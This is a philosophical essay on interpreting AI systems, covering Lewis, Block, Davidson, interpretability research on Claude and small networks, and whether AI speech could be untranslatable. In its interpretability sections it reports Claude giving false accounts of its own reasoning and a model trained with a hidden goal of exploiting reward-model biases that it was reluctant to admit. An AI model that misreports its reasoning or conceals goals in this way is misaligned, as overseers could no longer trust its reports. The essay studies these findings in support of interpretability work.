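Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) allows far more evidence about an imaginary person, Karl: the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what he would have done in other circumstances.

Lewis was not proposing a way to find out about anyone. The interpreter who knows everything is a device for asking which facts make it true that Karl believes, say, that snow is white. Six principles connect the physical facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, though Karl need only conform to them for the most part:

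- Charity: Karl believes what we would have believed on his evidence, and wants what we would have wanted in his place.
- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move as he does.
- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other.
- Generativity: the meanings of Karl's sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
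- Manifestation: what Karl is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes.
- Triangle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we put them in his language or in ours.

These principles require surprisingly little information about what is inside Karl, given how much the interpreter knows. To apply Charity, the interpreter needs to know what evidence Karl has had, and to apply Rationalisation, how he moves. The interpreter could learn both without looking inside his head.

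*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) makes the inside matter more, adding the example of a mass-produced calculator. A certain state of its hardware counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this type. If a fault in one calculator stops the state from doing its usual job, Lewis thinks the calculator still has that number in the register when it is in that state, because we interpret the type as a whole. Similarly, Karl might believe he is a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include this belief, because he is in the state that amounts to it in other people.

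Suppose that, in ordinary copies of a language model, a certain pattern of activity makes the model treat the user as a liar. On Lewis's view, a copy damaged so that the pattern has no effect may still believe that the user is lying. Nobody could discover this by talking to it. But whether the copy has this belief depends on which other systems are of the same kind, and it is hard to say whether a model and a heavily retrained version of it are. Lewis accepts that when different choices of kind lead to different interpretations, there may be no fact about which is right.

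### A machine with every reply in store

Block (1981) gives the best-known argument that inner organisation matters in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argues that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in whether they can think, because they produce that behaviour in different ways.

Block's example is a machine built to converse for an hour. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a huge team that writes down every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.

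The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. He compares it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build the machine in practice. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At about a hundred sentences an hour, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

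Block does not require thinkers to resemble us. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works on quite different principles, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes some kinds of processing but allows many others, including alien ones.

### How an interpretivist can reply

An interpretivist could accept that the machine thinks. Cameron (2013) takes this position in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* and argues that we should distrust our intuition that the machine doesn't think. Dennett's test for real patterns seems to support this view, since a description of Aunt Bertha's beliefs and habits would be far shorter than the list of replies.

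*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) argues against the idea that all the intelligence belongs to the team that wrote the table. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. Other software could gradually rewrite it to calculate less and look up more stored results, until only a table remained. The table could then produce puns that no team had thought of. McDermott concludes that if we would grant mental states to the original program, we should grant them to the table too. This makes Block's verdict less obvious, but many small changes to a program can still add up to a large one.

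A more cautious reply is to tell the interpreter about a system's internal structure when it matters. *AI Wellbeing* explains that interpretivists usually appeal only to what an interpreter could notice without knowing a believer's inner structure. But Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, points out that the theory does not strictly need this restriction. If we would stop attributing beliefs to someone on learning that he was a hollow shell controlled from Mars, we can let the interpreter know whether he is one. We could also let the interpreter know whether a system is a lookup table. This would protect interpretivism from Block's example, but it would concede most of what Block wanted to prove.

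The example does less damage to the idea that outputs can be understood from the outside. Anyone who reads English could understand the machine's replies, and the team meant something by each of them. But an outsider would be wrong about whose thoughts the replies express.

### Memorised answers

A language model is far too small to hold Block's table, but it could still have memorised the answers to particular questions. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, raises this sort of worry about a study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by the psychology of intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we have good reason to think that something like adult reasoning produced the answer, because children's brains are like adults'. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, and it was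 trained on much of the internet.

Grzankowski compares the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was really reacting to its handler's unconscious movements. He concludes that researchers should look inside the models. Hans is an odd example, though, because the psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this without looking inside the horse. He had people ask Hans questions to which they did not know the answers.

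Looking inside a model can still give more direct evidence of how it reached an answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity representing Dallas being in Texas, followed by activity representing Austin being the capital of Texas, rather than a memorised answer to the whole question. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Correct answers about other cities would also count against memorisation, but this experiment shows the steps that led to this particular answer.

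### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same research project produced the best-known example of a language model doing something in an unfamiliar way. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They divided its activity into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, and traced how features affect one another.

Children usually learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Claude might have used this method, or it might have memorised the total. It did neither. Instead, two processes ran side by side:

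- One process estimated the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other worked out the last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for answers ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer Claude gave.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do it without such guidance. Training rewarded right answers and plausible explanations, but nothing required the explanations to match the method Claude used.

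The last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as when the model was predicting the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 is from 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the label is right and the model uses the feature to add.

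Claude's method of addition is only partly alien. People also memorise sums of single digits, often estimate an answer before working it out, and can be wrong about how they reached a conclusion. But the way the model combines a rough answer with an exact last digit seems unusual.

The false explanation matters more to an interpreter than the odd method. "95" means 95 however Claude reached it, but Claude's statement about carrying the 1 is a false description of its own processing. In another case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. An interpreter should therefore treat a model's account of its reasoning as another output to check. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, however, because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the processing, even for short prompts.

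### Addition on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported a stranger method in 2023. They trained a small network to do addition modulo 113, which works like a clock numbered from 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37.

The network learned to turn each number into an angle. For a number a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the angles go round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113. If x and y are the angles for the two numbers to be added, the network can combine their sines and cosines with a rule from school trigonometry:

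cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores each possible answer as cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle for that answer. The right answer scores 1 because the angles cancel out.

With a single value of k, wrong answers may score almost as well as the right one. An answer that is off by one scores 0.998 when k is 1, but −0.94 when k is 50. The network added up the scores for about five values of k, which made the right answer stand out.

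This network also provides a small, real counterpart to Block's thought experiment. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so a table could answer them all and would behave exactly like the finished network. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on about 30 per cent of the questions. At first it memorised those answers and did badly on the rest. After much more training, it used the trigonometric method to answer nearly all the questions correctly. Someone who tested it only on the training questions would have seen the same perfect score before and after the change. Looking inside the network revealed a difference that would affect its answers to new questions.

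People could understand the network's answers without knowing about the trigonometry behind them. Once researchers had worked out the method, they could explain it in ordinary mathematics, though few people would think of adding that way.

### Do different models end up alike?

These two examples suggest that models may use many strange methods, but there is also evidence that different models organise information in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, because they are all approaching the same statistical picture of the world.

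Researchers can't directly compare the numbers inside two models, because one model may represent a picture with 1,000 numbers and another with 4,000. Instead, they give both models the same items and compare which items each model represents as similar. For example, they might take a photograph of a rabbit, list the ten other items closest to it in each model, and count how many appear on both lists. They can even compare an image model with a language model that is given the captions.

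Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The best score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. That is far above chance, which would give about 0.01 if each list contained ten items out of a thousand, but most of the items on the models' lists were still different.

Some of the apparent agreement may come from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 pairs to choose from, while two with 50 layers give 2,500. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that any remaining similarity is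 accidental, and use the resulting scores as a baseline.

After the correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater similarity largely disappears for three measures of overall structure but remains clear for three based on nearest neighbours. Models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Similarly, an underground railway map shows which stations are next to each other but not the true distances between them.

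Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match among layers can itself cause the loss of overall similarity. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", which seems fair for convergence of neighbourhoods but too strong for convergence beyond them.

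It is also unclear what would count as two models having the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that almost any two models will match if the standard is loose enough and the items few enough, while hardly any will if the standard is strict enough. Two models may also match on one collection of items but not on another.

The hypothesis would be most useful for interpreting an AI if models were converging on human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests a version of this idea by checking whether what makes models more like each other also makes them more like human brains. But models learn from text and pictures that people made, so we should expect some similarity to people even if there is no single best way to represent the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar patterns may only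 reflect shared correlations, and that researchers need to study how a system uses a pattern before deciding what it represents.

Networks with similar representations can also compute in different ways. Two networks could both represent 36 as close to 37, while one adds by carrying digits and the other by using angles.

### Beliefs, goals and thought logging

A list of active concepts does not reveal a system's attitudes, so Chalmers wants researchers to look for the attitudes themselves, a project he calls propositional interpretability. His long-term goal is a "thought logging" system that would record what an AI believes, wants and supposes from moment to moment.

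For a chess program, the log might record that the program has the goal of winning, gives a certain queen move an 80 per cent chance of winning, and then adopts the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes endless other claims that follow from it, such as that it is raining or snowing. Chalmers suggests recording only active or important attitudes. The log could also give the system's reasons by showing which attitudes led to later ones.

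Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to have a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders used in training, by exploiting their biases. The model was reluctant to admit this, but interpretability tools revealed features connected with the biases. The researchers already knew about the goal because they had put it there. In an unfamiliar model, the same features might mean only that the model knows about the biases, as an honest researcher would, and not that it aims to exploit them.

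To tell a belief from a goal, we have to look at what a state does. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what a state represents. Information concerns what normally causes the state, and use concerns its effects. A belief that graders prefer long answers should weaken when the model sees evidence that they don't, while a goal of pleasing graders should remain and lead the model to try something else. An interpreter could test this by changing the state or the evidence and watching what the model does.

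So even with complete access to a network, we still have to interpret it. We need principles that connect its physical states to beliefs and desires, like those Lewis proposed for Karl. We may also need facts about the system's surroundings, if Putnam and other externalists are right that content depends on them. Inner evidence may still leave some indeterminacies unresolved, though Lewis held that if two different interpretations fit all our constraints perfectly, we must have missed a constraint.

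### Tools for reading a network

Researchers have several ways to look for such states, and each gives only part of a thought log.

A probe is a small program that learns to detect one piece of information in a network's activity. In a study Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on moves in the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell which squares held black or white pieces. The probes worked, which suggests the network keeps track of the board. But a probe might detect information the network never uses, so the researchers changed the activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one. The network then made moves that suited the altered board.

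This is strong evidence, but it depends on knowing the right answers in advance. Researchers can train a probe on Othello because they can check where the pieces are, but they have no list of a language model's goals to train one on. A probe also detects only the features that someone thought to look for.

Sparse autoencoders avoid this last problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Chalmers describes one with 34 million features, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Researchers used it on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, though they had not set it up to look for bridges. When they strengthened this feature, Claude's output kept returning to the bridge.

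Its results are harder to read as thoughts. The features mostly resemble single concepts, so a list might include "Australia" and "hot" without showing whether the model thinks that Australia is hot. Other research has had some success in finding which concepts a model connects, for instance that it is Greg who lives in Italy. Some features may not be concepts. One is active when Claude flatters people, but a person can flatter others without thinking about flattery, and the same may be true of Claude.

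More recent methods describe a model's internal states in English. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained a similar system on a wider range of tasks. It could identify some things a model had learned in additional training, even when they did not appear in the model's input text.

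These methods come closest to a thought log, since one can ask directly what a model is trying to do. They are also the easiest to trust too much, because the language model that answers can sound fluent even when the activations don't contain the answer, and it may be guessing from the topic. Like a probe, it must be trained on examples with known answers, which are scarce for goals and beliefs. An interpreter should still test its description of a state by changing that state and checking whether the behaviour of the model being studied changes as predicted.

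### What human descriptions leave out

All these tools describe a network in terms that people already understand, so their descriptions might be clear but wrong if the model had alien concepts. A probe for familiar concepts would miss the alien ones, and a system trained to answer in English would have to use the nearest English words.

The first researchers to study a network trained on Othello games looked for black pieces and white pieces in its activity, because people describe the board that way. In 2023, Nanda and two colleagues found that the activity is simpler to describe in terms of "mine" and "theirs", from the perspective of the player about to move. The earlier probes had worked, but their categories didn't quite match the network's. However, "mine" and "theirs" are also ordinary human concepts, so the case shows that researchers can choose the wrong human concepts even when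 suitable ones exist.

Sparse autoencoders are better able to pick up unfamiliar concepts. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Claude itself interpreted the features, and just under half seemed interpretable. The rest could represent things we have no words for, or they could be artifacts of the method. Even a good label may be only approximate. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to some other bridges.

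Lewis saw a version of this problem in Karl's case. He assumed for simplicity that our languages can describe all the shapes and tunes that might figure in Karl's thoughts, and admitted that this may be false. Chalmers thinks a thought log may need new notation for propositions that English can't express. Mathematics already does some of this work. Nobody could explain the network that adds on a clock by talking only about ones, tens and carrying, but a few lines of trigonometry are enough. (Another option is to coin new words for a machine's concepts and teach them to people.)

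The objection is not fatal, because we can find out whether a description leaves something out by testing its predictions. Someone who knows only an accurate label should be able to predict which new inputs will activate the feature, and what will happen when researchers strengthen or remove it. Suppose an engineer finds a feature in the lender's network that responds to most people who later default, and labels it "likely to default". If it also responds strongly to Lucie and a thousand others who have nothing obvious in common and nearly all repay, the label is missing something. The engineer can learn this from the failed predictions before anyone knows what those people share.

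## Could there be meaningful speech that humans could not translate?

An engineer who mislabels one category in the lender's network can discover her mistake because she understands nearly everything else the system does. She would have no such understanding to rely on if she met a language that nobody could translate any part of. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of the idea of such a language. If he was right, an AI system whose messages nobody could translate would not be saying anything.

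In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) responded to the view that different cultures or periods organise experience through different systems of concepts. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf believed that the Hopi language contains a picture of reality too alien to match up with English. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists from different traditions "live in different worlds". Davidson noticed that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant, and that Kuhn described old science very well in modern terms. Differences that one language can describe so easily can't be very deep. He therefore took failure of translation as the test of whether two systems of concepts really differ, and asked whether we can make sense of complete or even partial failure.

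### Davidson's argument

1. Davidson begins with a tempting short argument. Any evidence that we can't interpret some activity in our language is also evidence that the activity isn't speech, so nothing could show that an untranslatable language exists. He agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument unsatisfactory, because it does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language.

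2. He then looks for a better reason in the connection between speech and belief. A woman who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright has to present herself as believing it, and has to intend to do so. It seems unlikely that we could attribute such exact beliefs and intentions to her without translating her words. Davidson admits that his case is still obscure until he can say more about how the two are related.

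3. One might try to reach an untranslatable language by small steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are translating anything. If one of them tells us so, we are relying on our own translation of Saturnian, and such an odd report would make us wonder whether we had got it right.

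4. Perhaps something could count as a language because of its relation to the world, whether or not we can translate it. People say that languages organise reality, or that they fit the evidence. But nobody can organise a wardrobe without arranging the things in it, and a language that arranged the things we know about would be a lot like ours. As for fitting the evidence, a theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is simply true. So an alien system of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

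5. This description is useful only if we understand truth independently of translation. The logician Alfred Tarski held that a theory of truth for a language must yield a certain kind of statement for every sentence in it, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The last three words translate the German sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson thinks that Tarski captured our best idea of how truth works, and concludes that we don't understand it apart from translation.

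6. Davidson treats partial failure separately. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different place.) She may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if she has a clear view, she probably uses "yawl" differently from us. We can work this out only because we agree with her about nearly everything else. Davidson concludes that differences show up only against a large background of agreement, and that no evidence can force us to call a difference one of concepts and not one of beliefs. We could therefore never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from our own.

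Davidson thought that if we can't make sense of saying that speakers have different systems of concepts, we can't make sense of saying that they share one either. He therefore did not conclude that all speakers share one system.

If Davidson's argument works, any meaningful speech must be speech that humans could recognise and translate. The points about belief and agreement concern what we need in order to treat someone as a speaker, so they show at most that we could translate any speech we had recognised. To rule out meaningful speech that we could never recognise, Davidson needs the claim about truth, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

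### Understanding without translating

*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) argues that we can recognise speech without translating it. People can tell that a message is in code before they break the code, and travellers recognise that the locals are talking without understanding a word. Similarly, we take the Linear A tablets for writing, although no one has deciphered them. Davidson could reply that we do so because people made them, and every human script we have deciphered has turned out to be translatable. We would have less to go on with a stream of signals from a machine or another planet.

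Sankey's more important point is that people can understand a language without translating it. Children learn their first language with no other language to translate it into. Bilingual people don't usually translate in their heads during a conversation. And whoever first translated a foreign language must have understood it before translating it.

He uses this point to defend Kuhn. Eighteenth-century chemists spoke of "dephlogisticated air". The phrase sometimes referred to oxygen, but the vocabulary of the oxygen theory that replaced theirs has no equivalent for it. A historian can still learn the old theory and explain it in English. This is not a paradox, because the old and new chemical vocabularies are both small parts of English, and the historian can use the rest of the language to compare them. Davidson's argument is about complete languages, whereas Kuhn's claims were about special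 vocabularies within one.

Sankey also attacks the claim about truth. He imagines a linguist who masters a language called Alien that doesn't translate into English. She notices that Alien speakers have a word, T, which they attach to the names of sentences. They are willing to call a sentence T in exactly the circumstances in which they are willing to assert the sentence itself. English speakers use "is true" in the same way, so the linguist has good reason to think T is the Alien word for "true". She can tell this without translating any Alien sentence.

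Davidson's position is harder to defend because he concedes that translation can fail for a few sentences in a language we otherwise understand. Ordinarily, either such a sentence or its negation is true, but we can't say so if our notion of truth covers only what we can translate. Davidson might reply that we could add new words to English and then translate the sentence. Sankey answers that this changes English, and that a sentence doesn't become true or false only when English acquires the words for it.

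If Sankey is right, an interpreter who had learned the language could still fully understand an untranslatable output. But the Alien example does not show that there could be a language no human could learn, because the linguist in it is human and has mastered Alien.

### What we can conceive and what exists

In 1986 the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson confuses what exists with what we can conceive. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities will never understand general relativity, and Nagel asks us to imagine a whole species in which everyone has the mental age of a nine-year-old. If one of them became a philosopher and argued that nothing could exist beyond what their species could understand, they would be wrong. Similarly, some other beings may be able to understand things that we never could.

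Sankey makes the related criticism that Davidson assumes an idea has no content unless we have a test for when it applies. Even if we could not verify that an untranslatable language was a language, or form a clear idea of one, such a language might still exist.

Nagel seems right that there could be meaningful speech that humans could not translate. But his example doesn't illustrate a total failure of understanding well, because nine-year-olds understand most of what adults say. They can follow a physicist who is ordering lunch, which gives them excellent evidence that the physicist is also saying something meaningful when the subject turns to relativity. The example makes it plausible that we could recognise some speech as meaningful without understanding it. For speech that we couldn't even recognise, Nagel has only the general point that what exists isn't limited to what we can understand.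 This shows that meaning doesn't logically require a human who could detect it, but it gives us no reason to think that any particular signal has a meaning.

Cappelen and Dever doubt that radical interpretation would always work even if Davidson described it correctly. One reason is that an interpreter may have no categories that match an AI system's, which would leave its outputs recognisable but not legible. A more basic problem is that the method works by attributing beliefs and desires, and some AI systems may have neither. Davidson would presumably say that a system without beliefs isn't speaking. Cappelen and Dever would rather look for another method, perhaps one that starts from the human purposes the system serves. (They now think that ChatGPT does have beliefs, so this problem is more relevant to simpler systems such as Lucie's.)

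### Wittgenstein's lion

"If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*. The remark can be read in more than one way, although at first it sounds like a flat denial of Davidson's view, since the lion is talking and we can't understand it.

Cappelen and Dever take Wittgenstein to mean that a lion's "form of life" is too different from ours for us to understand its speech. They aren't sure exactly what a form of life is, so they offer their own version of the idea. Contents have certain roles in human life. For example, they help explain what people do, and they let people keep track of particular objects and pass on information about them. These roles depend on the kind of creatures we are. If contents had no such roles in a speaker's life, we might not be able to work out what its words meant, or even whether they meant anything.

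They are fairly optimistic about lions, however, because lions also perceive things and pursue goals. A better example is the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, a vast living thing with no obvious goals. AI systems may have no appetites or fears, which would make them less like us than lions are. But they are more like us in the jobs they do, because people build them for familiar tasks such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones.

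Another reading draws on the passage just before the remark, where Wittgenstein describes a country with traditions so strange that even a visitor who has mastered the language may not understand the people. "We cannot find our feet with them," he wrote. On this reading, we might be able to translate the lion's sentences and still have no idea why it said them. Davidson could accept this. A language model might write, in plain English, that it would rather not work on Tuesdays. Most people would understand the words but not why the model wrote them.

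### How strange could a language be?

Davidson asks what could convince us that something is a language. Matti Eklund is more interested in which languages are possible, whether or not we could identify them. Eklund points out in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* that someone who knew everything about how human languages work would still not know how language works in general.

In *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, Mahant (2025) sums up Eklund's main argument for alien languages as "Why not?" Human languages are a small sample produced by one species, and Eklund thinks it would be a miracle if they included every possible kind. He also rejects particular arguments that alien languages are impossible. But he doesn't think every difference from our languages would make a language alien.

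The mildest way a language could differ from ours is in having odd predicates, which are words that describe what something is like. In an example from Cappelen and Dever, people in some community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports and much else, and finds a crucial factor. To show what it has found, it points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. We may have no word or description for what these have in common. Eklund compares such a category to the artificial colour word "grue". He thinks there could obviously be languages full of such words, and that we might find them almost impossible to learn. But the words would still be predicates, like "green". Cappelen and Dever call this alien content, whereas Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure.

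A language would be stranger if its words belonged to unfamiliar grammatical categories. "Socrates is wise" names something and then says something about it, and most philosophers assume that the world contains objects and properties for such sentences to describe. In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, Eklund imagines an explorer who returns from a distant planet. The inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology, but their words don't fit any of our categories. The explorer learned their language by living among them and taught some of them English. Those students learned when to use English sentences but couldn't believe that the sentences were ever true, because they found it incredible that reality could contain objects and properties.

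A detailed example of meaningful speech that humans could not translate is hard to give, because a language can look stranger than it is. In a language whose sentences consist only of names, "Socrates Plato" could mean, by convention, that Socrates and Plato are the same person. In a language whose sentences consist only of predicates, "mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. These languages look odd, but anything said in them can also be said in English.

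Eklund therefore suggests taking a mistaken theory of human language and supposing it is true of some other language. Gottlob Frege, for example, thought predicates refer to a special kind of thing that no name or noun phrase can refer to. This seems false of English, where the noun phrase "what the predicate 'is a horse' refers to" appears to refer to such a thing. But perhaps the words of some other language work as Frege described. Eklund admits that the same difficulty may return, because English speakers could also say "what that alien word refers to".

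Finally, a language might have no sentences that are true or false. Eklund doesn't find this very strange in itself, because some philosophers already think that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. A language would be more alien if it described the world using something other than truth. For example, the meaning of a sentence might depend on what would prove it, even though the language's speakers knew that a sentence could be true without being provable. Eklund thinks that if one such alternative is possible, there are probably many.

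If languages of these kinds are possible, an output can be meaningful without being legible. It may also be hard to recognise as alien. Mahant observes that if a strange-looking sentence can have an ordinary content, an ordinary-looking sentence might have an alien one. Speakers on another planet could make the exact sounds of English and express something quite different. To find out whether they do, we would need to know how their sentences are connected to contents, which may depend on their conventions and mental abilities.

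Eklund considers whether this could be true of present AI. On Noam Chomsky's view, humans acquire language using inborn structures specific to language. Language models use general learning methods, so their sentences might not have the structure of human sentences, even if the words are the same. Eklund stresses that this is speculation, and he sees no reason why a general learner couldn't learn English with its usual structure. The possibility seems more serious for a language that AI systems developed by themselves, since nothing would push it towards the structure of human languages.

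### Why the rock still isn't talking

The owner of the pet rock could also ask "Why not?" to defend the claim that the rock speaks. Someone who takes alien languages seriously therefore needs a reason to deny that quartz crystals can make a rock say that it is snowing.

Cappelen and Dever compare meaning with economics. Suppose we meet creatures who have no banks, jobs or money. We could still discover that they were in a recession, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity, and theirs might be a decline in barter. But it would make no sense to say that, for them, a recession is when they all need haircuts, because haircuts have nothing to do with economic activity. In the same way, the position of a rock's crystals has nothing to do with whether a message about snow is true.

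This reply relies on knowing what contents are. It works if they are truth conditions, but the strangest languages on Eklund's list have no truth conditions. In such cases, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what contents are for. They imagine an obscure AI system that guides the world economy, and someone who claims that its outputs stand for probabilities over strategies in certain games. These contents would be very unusual, but we judge the system by how well it steers the economy and how well it organises itself to spot opportunities for doing so. If attributing these contents helps us understand its successes and failures, they serve much the same purpose as contents do for us. Attributing a message to the rock explains nothing, because the rock has no successes or failures.

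The comparison shows that a pattern needs more than strangeness to be meaningful. There must be some explanation of how it comes to have content and what that content does. Humans may not always be able to discover that explanation, so the comparison does not prove that every meaningful output is recognisable. It does justify refusing to accept that an output means something when nobody can offer such an explanation.

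### Can English say "flurg"?

Richardson (2026) argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that human languages can represent anything that any language can. Suppose angels speak a language with alien categories, and one of them uses the word "flurg". An English speaker can introduce a new word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever the angels refer to with "flurg", if anything. We often introduce names this way. If we decide to call the man who robbed the grocery store "Pete the Robber", we can talk about Pete without knowing who he is. It seems we can likewise use F to talk about whatever the angels are talking about.

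Eklund had already considered this move. He accepts that F might refer to the right thing, but denies that F represents that thing in the way "flurg" does. Suppose we stipulate that the letter "A" means that Socrates is wise. The letter and the sentence "Socrates is wise" would then have the same meaning, but the sentence shows that the fact involves a thing and a property, and the letter seems not to.

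Richardson replies that we can fix this with another stipulation. If the crossbar of the "A" stands for Socrates and the upside-down "V" for being wise, then the fact that they are joined represents Socrates being wise, and the letter displays as much structure as the sentence. We could do something similar for F by stipulating that it has whatever structure makes the angels' word a good representation of its object. Richardson grants that this may be hard or even impossible in practice, but sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle.

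The trick with the letter "A" works because we already know what "Socrates" and "is wise" stand for. We know nothing of the kind about "flurg". A scholar could stipulate that "zorp" means whatever a certain sign in Linear A means, and has the same structure. If the sign has a meaning, "zorp" might now have it as well, but the scholar wouldn't have deciphered anything. So even if Richardson is right that English can express whatever the angels say, it doesn't follow that anyone who speaks English could tell what that is. (Sankey would add that we have changed English, not translated "flurg" into it.)

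Richardson agrees that human speakers of the angels' language would be missing something, which he thinks is a kind of understanding. Philosophers disagree about what it is to understand a remark such as "The cat is on the mat." On one view, the hearer recognises that the words mean that the cat is on the mat. Richardson calls this indirect understanding, because it involves a thought about the words. On the other view, the hearer simply thinks, or comes to believe, that the cat is on the mat, which is direct understanding. He argues that we could understand an alien language indirectly but probably not directly, because we might lack the mental abilities to have the thoughts it expresses.

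His claim about indirect understanding seems too generous. He compares our grasp of "flurg" to the way people can understand the word "water" without knowing about hydrogen and oxygen. But those people can usually recognise water and know that they can drink it. Someone who knows only that "flurg" refers to whatever the angels use it for could not pick out a flurg from other things, and knows little more about the word's meaning than someone who has just heard it for the first time.

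Richardson ends by proposing that a language is alien if directly understanding all of it requires mental resources that human languages don't use, or requires using familiar ones in a fundamentally different way. His main example is a language that one can understand only by forming mental images. Humans might be able to learn it, since they can form such images, but it would still be alien if no human language requires doing so. He also allows that there may be facts no human could represent in thought, because the stipulations that work for public words may not work for thoughts.

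On this account, whether an output is legible depends partly on the reader's mind. An AI system might use only words English has, or could easily add, and still express thoughts its readers could not have.

### Does a language model live in its own world?

Language models process text in ways unlike human thought, yet most of what they write is easy to read. In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), Fazi argues that such a model builds a "representational reality" inside itself. She draws on Immanuel Kant's idea of synthesis, by which a mind combines many representations into a unified whole, and thinks a language model does something similar with its vectors. But the model has no senses, so it builds a world of its own rather than a picture of ours. For example, it can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare" through patterns in text, but it won't connect either word with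 childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees that language models produce real language by synthesis, but uses Davidson's argument to reject the idea that they have a separate world. We have no neutral position from which to compare the model's world with ours. If translation between them failed completely, we would have no reason to think that the model was producing language. In practice, we constantly notice particular mistakes, such as an invented court case. Denson argues that we can identify these as mistakes only because most of the model's text is about the same things we talk about.

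Denson also asks why we can understand language models if we couldn't understand Wittgenstein's lion. A model has no body or senses, so its form of life, if it has one, is further from ours than a lion's. He answers that its words come from people who share our form of life. Their individual beliefs don't survive the conversion of text into vectors, but together they shape what the model writes and connect it to the world everyone shares.

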